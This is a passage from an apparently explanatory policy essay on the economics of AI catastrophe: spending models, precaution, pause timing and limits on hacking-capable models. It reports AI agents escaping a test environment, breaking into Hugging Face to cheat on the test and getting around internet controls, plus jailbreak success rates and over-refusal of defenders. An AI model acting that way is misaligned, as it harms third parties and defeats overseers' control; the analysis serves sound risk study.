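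Spending an amount x lowers the probability of extinction to

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that unlimited spending could remove, and α sets how fast spending removes that share. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ is 50%, and spending one year's GDP removes half of the removable risk. That cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Spending a second year's GDP cuts it to 0.625%, and no amount of spending can cut it below 0.5%.

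Spending is at its best level when another dollar of it does exactly as much good as another dollar of consumption. That gives

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v,

where η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of a remaining life in years of consumption, about 180. With a cautious η of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so the person should spend nearly 1.8% of GDP. Lashkari puts a double question mark against that 0.01. The full model implies an η of 0.275 in the baseline and recommends spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years.

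The table changes one input at a time.

| Input, with its baseline value | Lower value | Share of GDP | Higher value | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending (1%) | 0.5% | 8.3% | 2% | 23.2% |
| Share of the risk that money could ever remove (50%) | 20% | 5.9% | 80% | 20.8% |
| Part of that share removed by one year's GDP (50%) | 20% | 7.2% | 80% | 12.5% |
| Value of a life ($10 million) | $5 million | 8.3% | $15 million | 20.2% |
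| Years until the danger (10) | 5 | 16.9% | 20 | 10.2% |

Better technology can lower the recommended share, as in the third row, because reducing the risk then takes less money. Concern for one future generation as large as the present one raises the share from 15.8% to 29.5%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The recommended share averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. When he let the risk go as high as 10% instead of 2%, the average rose to 20.7%.

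### A problem with the recommended shares

These shares look much too high by Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years' GDP and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He values removing the entire 1% risk at 1.2 years' GDP, allowing for people being ten years older when the danger arrives. Removing a third of it is then worth about 0.4 years' GDP, so the recommended spending is roughly four times what the benefit is worth.

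The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model values a life in single years of consumption but measures spending as a share of a ten-year period, so it compares the lives saved with one year of sacrifice instead of ten. With both in the same units, every share in the table becomes zero. In the baseline, spending is then worthwhile only if the risk without it is above about 2.4%. At 5%, the median answer in surveys of AI researchers, the corrected share is 8.3% of GDP, and at 10% it is 15.8%.

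Jones claims that concern for people alive today is enough to justify large spending. The corrected figures support this claim at a 5% risk but not at a 1% risk. Concern for the future also matters more than he suggests, since counting one future generation raises the corrected spending share at a 1% risk from zero to about 5%.

The correction doesn't show that the world already spends enough. Jones's curve makes the first billion dollars hardly more effective than the hundredth billion, but sensible funders would pay for the cheapest and most useful work first. In slides from August 2025, he calls it straightforward to justify spending $100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of GDP. Over ten years that is $1 trillion. If we count only 330 million American lives, at $10 million each, the spending has to lower the probability of extinction by 0.03 percentage points to be worthwhile. His curve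 gives a reduction of about 0.01 points, so the first trillion would have to work about three times as well as he assumes. That is quite possible, but nobody has evidence either way.

### Which inputs have data behind them

Economists have good data on consumption and a large literature on what people pay to avoid small risks of death. Jones chose a conservative 1% for the risk, below the survey estimates. The ten-year figure is a guess based on the pace of AI progress. The two numbers that describe what money can achieve are pure assumptions, so Jones tries almost every value from 0% to 100%.

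The simulations can't make up for missing data, because their average depends on the ranges he chose. A sceptic who let the risk vary from 0% to 0.2% would find that the best amount to spend is zero in most runs. Lashkari adds that the wording of a survey question can affect the answers.

He also asks whether a government should average over its uncertainty. It could instead judge each level of spending by the least favourable probability it considers plausible. Like maximin, this rule can favour doing nothing. That happens here if the least favourable view is that the danger is high and money can't reduce it.

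### Shulman and Thornley's cheaper programme

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, ask whether one particular programme passes the test that US agencies already apply to road safety. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Combining Toby Ord's estimates for AI (10%), engineered pandemics (3%) and nuclear war (5%) gives about 17% over the next century, or 1.85% a decade. Their programme of measures against all three would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. The calculation uses deliberately unfavourable values:

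- The programme lowers the probability of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points.
- Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
- At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
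- Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Counting only those years leaves $517 billion in benefits, so the programme still passes the cost-benefit test. The calculation doesn't depend on whether humanity would recover, how many people might live in the future or whether their absence would be a loss. It also excludes foreigners' lives, so a voter who cares only about living Americans should accept the result if the inputs are right.

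Shulman and Thornley prefer this argument partly because voters would reject the alternative. If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, governments should demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk. For projects that mainly help future people, such as refuges, Shulman and Thornley would have governments spend only what citizens are willing to give. Even $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year.

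The 0.1-point reduction in risk is the weakest number. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a vast set of worlds like ours and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This makes the number easier to picture but adds no evidence. The programme would break even with a reduction of about 0.06 points, or 0.08 if only people already alive count. Shulman and Thornley also assume that spending is far more effective than Jones does. At the rate on his curve, $400 billion would lower an American's risk of death by about 0.0045 points, a twelfth of what they assume.

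The itemised costs come to about $320 billion, of which at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. Nearly all the rest is for biological defence, including $122 billion for a network to monitor water supplies for new pathogens. The record of past pandemics supports this biological spending. Pandemics like Covid-19 happen about once a century, and the last one cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, even if no pandemic were ever worse than Covid-19. AI safety research has no comparable record of past disasters to support it.

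The AI part, however, needs to reduce risk only slightly to be worthwhile. By the same arithmetic, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the decade's risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or about 1/700 of Ord's estimate for AI. If the danger is a hundredth of what Ord thinks, the money would have to remove about a seventh of it.

### A price for everyone dying at once

The price of a life is estimated from small risks of death, often around one in 10,000, and applying it to larger risks soon gives absurd results. At $10 million a life, a person should pay $5 million to avoid a 50% chance of death, but almost nobody has $5 million. Jones partly accounts for this by making each remaining dollar of consumption more valuable as people give up more.

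The change in each person's risk matters more here than the size of the disaster. Shulman and Thornley's programme would lower an American's risk of death by about one in 1,800 over a decade, which is fairly close to the risks in the original studies. The price is therefore reasonable for a programme like this, but much less reliable for removing a large risk of extinction.

Another difficulty is that everyone would die together. Lashkari asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of all individuals. In both calculations, a 1% chance that all 330 million Americans die counts the same as the certain death of 3.3 million. But a worker who accepts a dangerous job expects his children to survive him, and in an extinction they would die too. The price economists infer from his wages probably omits most of that loss. One could reply that 3.3 million deaths would leave millions of relatives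 grieving and extinction would leave none, but few people would find that reassuring.

Lashkari also mentions catastrophes that kill nobody, such as mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of power. A calculation that prices only deaths gives these no weight. Anyone who fears that people will survive but live under the permanent control of machines needs another way to value that loss.

### What the money could buy

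Jones ends his slides by asking which measures would work. He suggests slowing down while investing in safety research, or concentrating on narrow AI for fields such as medicine, and he wonders about taxing AI chips to pay for the research. Lashkari doubts that spending on safety can be separated from the pace of AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how fast companies can build. If so, people would have to wait for or forgo some of AI's benefits, and a model with a single sum x leaves out that loss.

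Money can certainly buy computing power. Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that diverts computing power from its customers to safety research. In one version of the model, this cuts the probability of catastrophe from 25% to 14%, and in another from 75% to 51%. These reductions are far larger than any in Jones's baseline, but they follow from assumptions about how quickly research produces safety knowledge. They show what would happen if safety research worked well, but a finance ministry can't use them to determine whether it does.

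Actual spending is small but rising fast. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the foundation, the largest private funder in the field, committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The entries in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which covers the main philanthropic funders, add up to about $0.57 billion for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Many entries are best guesses, and the totals count some money twice.

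According to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, 1% of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, nearly 170 times the philanthropic total for 2026. The true gap is smaller, partly because Manifund leaves out what companies and governments spend. Jones's 4% for Covid-19 was also lost output rather than a budget, so a fair comparison would include the cost of delayed releases and blocked users, but nobody appears to have added all of this up.

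The corrected model doesn't support jumping to 1% of GDP if the risk is 1%, but there is still a case for spending more than a few billion dollars. At $10 million a life, and counting only Americans, another $2 billion is worth spending if it lowers the probability of extinction by about one in 1.6 million. A funder can't observe a change that small, but it can check whether the last $2 billion produced methods that catch deceptive or disobedient models in tests, and keep expanding the budget as long as the spending produces such results.

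## A pause in AI development: precaution and the cost of delay

Safety research takes time, and AI systems keep getting more capable while researchers work. On 28 July 2026 employees of leading AI companies published a letter about this problem, *Pacing the Frontier*. On the first day 1,134 people signed it, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, but it doesn't call for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The signatories claim that the world currently lacks such tools (Fortune, 2026) and hope for "the option to buy time" (Reece, 2026).

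Others soon asked for more. In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on developers to agree immediately on a common pace (New York State Assembly, 2026). A week later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for "an extra year or two" in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace across the industry, and cooperating internationally, but Anthropic committed only to the evaluators.

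In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. In September, after an agent got around controls on its internet access, the company said it would pause most training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models. According to the Associated Press, it will resume training once it is confident in additional safeguards. President Trump has refused to slow AI development in the US. CBS News reported in late September that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

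A pause can therefore mean anything from one company halting some training for two weeks to every country halting it indefinitely. According to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a global ban on advanced AI through a treaty with no end date.

### Acting before anyone knows the probability

Nobody has measured how much any of these pauses would reduce the danger, so some people argue for restrictions on precautionary grounds. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, considers maximin a bad rule for regulation in general. In *Maximin* (2020) he allows that it may make sense when the worst outcome is catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability. Even then, he hesitates if removing the danger would be very expensive or sacrifice very large gains.

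In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) argues that AI is a prime example of a technology that calls for maximin. He was replying to Narayanan and Kapoor, who think governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk. Tokson objects that governments have long acted on dangers they could only roughly estimate, such as pandemics and climate change, and that waiting for exact figures could mean acting too late.

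Tokson's use of maximin is in tension with his claim that people can estimate the probability of extinction. He says they can estimate the probability of each step from precedents, such as AI that already beats people at narrow tasks and the many species humans have wiped out, and then multiply those probabilities. If the estimates are good enough to act on, a government can calculate an expected value and has less need for maximin. If they aren't, it is harder to say that the risk is substantial. Tokson says a majority of AI experts put the risk at 10% or more, but the median answer in the best-known survey was 5%.

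Maximin would also call for stronger measures than Tokson supports. He supports California's proposed SB 1047, which would have set basic safety requirements for developers, as a small first step. But maximin gives no reason to adopt a measure if the worst outcome would still be possible. Tokson mostly defends the weak form of precaution.

Price (2023) sums up that idea in *Big Bang, Low Bar*: the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Institutions already work this way when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Emergency departments admit many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is having one would be worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

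His main example is the space shuttle Challenger. The night before the launch in January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals on its boosters fail. Managers overruled them, the seals failed and all seven crew members died. NASA's management had aimed for a one-in-100,000 chance of losing a shuttle, while engineers estimated the chance at about one in 100.

Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that could kill everyone. His own principle implies a far lower limit. If an air accident kills 100 people, each flight causes 0.00001 deaths on average. An AI launch that could kill eight billion people would match that average only if its chance of doing so were at most one in 800 trillion. No safety argument could support such a figure, because the chance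 of a mistake in the argument would be much higher.

Price is therefore right that nobody can dismiss the danger as too unlikely to study. But a risk large enough to justify research may not be enough to justify stopping work. NASA would have lost little by waiting for warmer weather to launch Challenger, whereas we might lose a great deal by delaying AI.

### Danger on both sides

*Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022) describes a drug that would probably save thousands of people from heart disease but has a 0.001% chance of harming millions. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, forbids the drug, even though thousands would probably die without it. Drawing on Sunstein, the paper argues that a precautionary rule cannot guide a choice when both options carry a grave danger. AI might destroy humanity, but it might also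 cure the worst diseases, so the rule forbids both building it and holding it back.

This objection is stronger against maximin than against precaution in general. A pandemic, a war or a secret AI project could still cause extinction during a pause, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either option. The probability of extinction may still differ greatly between them. Someone who thinks a pause would halve that probability has a good reason to want one, but the reason depends on their estimate of the risk.

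Defenders of maximin reply that nobody can estimate the probability. Phillips-Robins answers, much as Carlsmith does, that a government is betting when it makes a choice, even if it never states a probability. Some defenders would apply precaution only above a minimum plausibility, but setting that minimum also requires a probability, and a government that has one might as well use it in a cost-benefit analysis.

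A government's probability estimates can be unreliable even when it has to act on them, and Phillips-Robins partly accepts this. He wants agencies to start with numerical estimates, treat them as suggestive when they involve extreme outcomes, and also give a convincing explanation in words.

### One release or the whole frontier

Even people who accept a precautionary rule have to decide what to apply it to. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, raises this problem in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. Suppose a regulator forbids any decision with more than a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Fifty new AI systems each have a one-in-10,000 chance and bring large benefits, so the regulator approves them all. Together they have about a one-in-200 chance, five times the limit. The rule allows each system when judged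 separately but forbids them as a group, and the precautionary principle doesn't determine which way to judge them.

Vredenburgh expects politicians to choose the narrow view, as they often have with climate change. A pause requires the wide view because it covers all frontier development in a single decision. This is an advantage over approving models one by one, but a pause stops harmless systems along with dangerous ones.

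A pause in training would also do much less about accumulative risk than about a single decisive disaster. Vredenburgh takes the idea of accumulative risk from Kasirzadeh. Banks, hospitals and ministries could keep adopting existing AI systems and become more fragile each year. Precaution against this would have to cover how institutions use AI, and Vredenburgh suggests something like the stress tests central banks run on lenders.

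People also can't count on an early accident to warn them. Before the financial crisis, banks that ran short of cash could borrow from one another, so the whole system grew weaker without the failures that would have led to stricter rules. Some philosophers think a serious but survivable AI accident is the most likely route to a ban. Vredenburgh replies that a regulator who kept the rules loose in the hope of such an accident would be using its victims as a mere means.

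### Growth against extinction

Jones took AI's development as given when he calculated how much to spend on safety. In an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), he asked how long people should keep using a dangerous AI. The 2023 working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, sets out the steps of his analysis.

Suppose that AI raises consumption per person by g = 10% a year and carries a δ = 1% chance each year of killing everyone. After T years of use, consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). To keep the model simple, Jones supposes that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once and that consumption then stays constant. The best T makes

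e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

as large as possible, where u(c) is the welfare that a person gets from consuming c and death counts as zero. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as

g > δ × v,

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. The first year of AI therefore brings a gain worth 10% of consumption and a risk worth 1% × 6 = 6%, and people should accept it.

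As people get richer, another dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. If welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, v is 6 plus the logarithm of how many times richer people have become. People should stop when v reaches g/δ = 10. The logarithm is then 4, so people are 55 times richer. At 10% growth a year, this takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction in that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.

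If the yearly risk is 2%, the first year's risk is as bad as losing 2% × 6 = 12% of consumption. That is more than the gain, so people should never start. The threshold is a risk of 1.67% a year. Jones calls both of his risk figures "completely made up", and nobody can estimate the true risk precisely enough to tell whether it is above or below that threshold.

Logarithmic welfare also has the strange consequence that a safer AI leads people to accept more total risk, because they use it for longer. If the risk of extinction is 0.5% a year, the optimal period of use under the formula is 140 years, which carries a 50% chance of extinction. If people survived, they would be more than a million times richer by the end.

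Most people would probably not risk their lives to become a million times richer instead of a thousand times richer. Jones uses γ, which is the same as Weitzman's η, to measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Logarithmic welfare has γ = 1. If γ is above 1, welfare has an upper limit, however much people consume. The table shows how much this matters. Its last two columns come from a second version of the model, in which people face the whole risk once, when they adopt AI, and get 2% growth if they don't adopt it.

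| γ | Best years of use at 1% a year | Total chance of extinction | Largest one-off risk worth taking | The same, if AI also halves death rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 in the last two columns) | 40 | 33% | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4% | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2% | 1.9% | 26.5% |

With γ = 2, even infinite consumption would justify a one-off extinction risk of at most 7.1%. Longer lives would justify a much larger risk, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. If everyone's life expectancy doubled and nothing else changed, someone who wanted to maximize their expected years of life would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction.

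The evidence about γ conflicts. Many economists use values above 1, and Jones finds lower ones unappealing because infinite wealth would then justify any risk short of certain extinction. But Lashkari cites studies finding that someone 10% richer pays about 5% to 10% more for safety, which implies a γ between 0.3 and 0.8. With γ = 2, that person would pay about 22% more. Under Jones's formula with γ = 0.5, people should keep using AI forever, even though extinction would eventually be almost certain. The studies observe people at today's incomes, so they are weak evidence about how people 55 times richer would value safety. Still, the cautious rows of the table depend on a value of γ that these studies don't support.

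Poor people also have more reason than rich people to accept risk from AI. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average should accept a yearly risk of up to 4%, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept at most 0.8%. A pause may therefore make sense for a wealthy country but not for a poor one, provided that AI's benefits would reach the poor country.

Jones's model compares using AI with not using it, so it does not include a pause in which researchers make AI safer. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best while the risk can still be lowered. An extension by Tom Houlden, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds the option to pause. A coding error affected its original results on pauses, and the corrected version recommends a pause under some assumptions.

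### How long to wait

Bostrom gives the fullest argument that waiting is itself dangerous. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths. He compares humanity to a heart patient who must decide whether to have a risky operation. An average person today has about 40 years left. If AI kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. People would then live longer on average with AI as long as its chance x of killing everyone satisfies

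(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which allows a risk of up to 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

This compares launching now with never launching, but it is also possible to launch later, when the risk is lower. In Bostrom's timing model, safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while people keep dying of other causes. The best time to launch is when waiting another year would cause as many deaths as it prevented. The table gives some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

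| Share of the risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow progress usually favours launching at once, because waiting achieves little. Very fast progress makes a short wait enough.

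These waits are probably too short even on Bostrom's own terms. They are based on a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which gives an average of 40 more years of life. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. The constant rate overstates deaths in the near future because most people alive are far from old age. With 0.8% in the same formula, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year rises from eight months to about 11 years, or a little less because today's population will age.

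Bostrom also deliberately counts only people who are already alive. Someone who cares mainly about future generations would wait much longer, because deaths from old age don't end humanity. For that person, the main risk of waiting is that something else destroys civilisation first. If the chance of that is 0.1% a year (an invented figure), the best wait in the same example is about 29 years.

Concern for people alive today doesn't always favour haste either. Olle Häggström, who is 58, fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, and calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. If the risk were 50% and safety work could cut it by a tenth each year, then even by the original table he should wait more than nine years.

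Bostrom thinks the best time to pause is after developers have built a superintelligent system but before they deploy it widely. Researchers could then study the real system instead of guessing what it will be like, so he expects safety to improve very quickly for weeks or months and fairly quickly for about another year. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. His argument is plausible if developers can contain the finished system. If it could escape or deceive them during testing, the danger would come before the pause began.

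### The price of a year

The break-even rule applies to a pause as it does to other controls. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.78% of the world's eight billion people. If AI would have prevented all of those deaths, a year's delay would lose as many lives on average as a rise of 0.78 percentage points in the chance of extinction. The true loss is probably much smaller, because new treatments need trials and factories, and researchers could keep using existing AI to look for drugs while companies stopped training more powerful general models.

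Lost income adds to this. If a pause keeps growth at 2% for a year when it would have been 10%, people are about 8% poorer in every later year than they would have been without the pause. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, that loss is as bad as a 1.3% chance of death. If AI would have raised growth only to 3%, the loss is as bad as about a 0.17% chance of death. These figures assume that welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, and they use today's value of life. They would be lower if people valued life more as they got richer.

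The next table adds the two costs together. In the column for large benefits, AI would have prevented every death and brought 10% growth. In the column for modest benefits, it would have prevented one death in ten and brought 3% growth.

| Chance of extinction without a pause | Share of it that a year's pause must remove, large benefits | Share of it that a year's pause must remove, modest benefits |
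|---|---|---|
| 1% | More than all of it | 24% |
| 5% | 42% | 5% |
| 20% | 11% | 1.2% |

Jones expects large benefits and large dangers to occur together, since an AI powerful enough to transform the economy is also the kind most likely to escape control. If so, the likelier combinations are at the bottom of the table's middle column and the top of its last column. Either way, a year of delay would be wasted if safety researchers learned nothing during it. To be worthwhile, Amodei's extra year or two would have to reduce risk at the rates in the table throughout.

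The table is also based on the assumption that everyone stops. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports growing agreement among AI's builders that development may soon need to slow down, but no company believes it can slow down alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July that he had discussed the "need" to slow down. A company that is six months ahead can pause for about six months before a rival catches up. If it pauses for longer, it keeps losing income while the rival creates the danger. Anthropic's policy reflects this problem, since its firmest promise to delay applies only while no rival is close behind.

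An international agreement would solve this only if countries could detect cheating. Bostrom warns that some countries might move their work into secret programmes, and that an exemption for national security could shift development to the military, with less public oversight. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving during a pause. If the computing power available to developers doubled every year, the first training run after a two-year pause could be four times as large as the last one before it, giving people less time to adjust to systems of intermediate strength.

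### A short pause and a permanent ban

A permanent ban gives up everything AI might achieve. For people alive today, that is hard to justify unless the risk is very high and safety research can't reduce it. A short pause avoids much of this objection because it only delays the benefits, and it lets people decide later with better information. Companies can resume development if the pause turns out to be unnecessary, whereas extinction can't be reversed.

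Pausing and resuming are also possible on a small scale. According to Fortune, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, then restored access. The suspension stopped one company's customers from using finished models, so it doesn't prove that governments could stop and restart training worldwide.

A pause isn't fully reversible either, because people who die waiting for a delayed treatment can't be brought back. Bostrom lists two other dangers. If governments call a pause too early and nothing bad happens, people may refuse a later one, when it would do more good. If governments don't say what would end the pause, it could become a permanent ban that nobody voted for.

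An agreement to pause AI development could make the end of the pause depend on safety tests. In one of Bostrom's models, developers launch sooner if their system keeps passing such tests and keep working on it if it fails. The tests he imagines are weak, so a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe still passes four times out of five. It would pass three tests in a row about half the time, even if the risk stayed at 20%. A pause tied to tests like these could end with most of the danger still there, so better tests may help more than a longer pause.

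Building those tests and ways to check what other countries are training is a small burden compared with a year of delayed treatments, and it doesn't require anyone to stop development yet. *Pacing the Frontier* proposes roughly this, and people who disagree about the probability of extinction could all support it. Governments that later agreed to a pause could specify the tests in advance and set a date when the pause would end unless they renewed it.

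## Limiting access to AI models that can hack

Besides pausing development, a company can limit who uses a finished model. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both limited access to models that are very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Cybercrime already costs a great deal every year, so these limits prevent some ordinary harm that people could in principle count. They also reduce the risk of an attack that disables much of the internet for weeks, which has never happened.

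### The two restrictions

Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026) and said it did not plan to make it generally available. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It expected other developers to have similar models before long and wanted defenders to get a head start. Anthropic also lacked safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous uses.

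OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but restricted access to some of its cyber features. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying subscribers were due to get Astra within days of its launch, but that only a small group of testers got its most powerful cyber features. Fortune (2026) reported that members of Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for approved defenders, got a version for common defensive tasks.

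Both companies have since widened access. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The same month it released Fable 5, a version of the next Mythos model with safeguards for general use. Since October any security team has been able to apply for one of three levels of access. By late November vetted organisations could use a newer model, described in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, at about a third of the original price. In November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work, for selected customers.

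### What has happened and what people infer

| Evidence | Harm that occurred | What people infer |
|---|---|---|
| Models completing attacks on simulated networks | None | They could carry out long attacks on real networks |
| Models finding thousands of unknown flaws | None known | Criminals with similar models could find such flaws first |
| OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face | Exposed data, stolen credentials and the cost of cleaning up | A less prepared victim could suffer much more |

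The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models on a simulated attack with 32 steps. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol completed it in seven of ten attempts and the older GPT-5.5 in two of ten. With so few attempts, two equally good models would show a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. A real network may also have staff who notice an intruder and respond.

The July intrusion into Hugging Face involved a real network with real defenders. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) said it was testing the models' hacking skills when they escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for information that would let them cheat on the test. They also entered four accounts on other services.

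According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that the agents had altered the public models it hosts, but it had to rebuild machines and replace credentials. When it published the disclosure, it was still checking whether the agents had reached any customer data. Neither company's account estimates the financial cost of the damage.

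Limiting which customers can use a model would not have prevented this incident, because the agents were running inside OpenAI's own test. The incident is better evidence for stronger containment and for training models to stay within the limits of a task. OpenAI later built a test based on the incident. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. The incident still supports limiting customer access indirectly, because a criminal with the same help from a model might do similar damage on purpose.

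The attack also showed that safeguards can hinder defenders. Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. A victim without suitable machines or staff who could set up such a model would have lost time during an attack.

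### The sum for ordinary cybercrime

Anthropic says cybercrime might cost around $500 billion a year, but concedes that the total is hard to estimate. If unrestricted release would have raised that cost by 1%, or $5 billion a year (about $420 million a month), a six-month restriction would have prevented $2.5 billion of harm. The 1% is invented, because nobody has measured how much either model would have helped criminals.

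But the restriction also keeps a useful tool from most defenders. By June, the first 50 or so organisations had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need tools like this, but the programme included only about 200 organisations after its June expansion. If open release would have let defenders outside the programme cut cybercrime by 1%, that would cancel the whole benefit of keeping the model from criminals. Whether the restriction reduces ordinary harm therefore depends on whether criminals or defenders would gain more from the model, and nobody has measured this either.

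OpenAI tested how often its models complete advanced cyber requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack, rather than refusing them. It published the results in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

| Model and level of access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, approved defenders (Daybreak Blue) | 2.0% |
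| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialist model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, approved specialists (Daybreak Red) | 95.0% |

Blue-level approval removes filters that can block everyday defensive work, but it made almost no difference to these requests. Professional testers who break into systems with the owner's permission would need Red-level approval. The figures don't measure how many honest users make such requests or what they lose when a model refuses.

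Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* repeats Anthropic's figure that Fable 5's safeguards pass requests to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions. This is the nearest thing to a count, but it includes biology and chemistry and doesn't separate honest users from attackers. The weaker model still helps these users, so they lose only the stronger model's extra help. But the burden probably falls heavily on a few professions. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models.

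The safeguards also let some misuse through. When OpenAI tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden cyber help, the model refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also runs separate filters and monitors accounts, so the real chance should be lower.

Checking who users are has similar weaknesses. In *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, Fernholz describes Max Justicz, a technology executive with a hobbyist's interest in security, who says he joined Daybreak Blue by uploading a photo of his driver's licence. He then used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a severe flaw in the Ubuntu operating system in two hours. Justicz reported the flaw and the maintainers fixed it, but a criminal using someone else's licence might have kept it secret.

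### Estimating what AI adds

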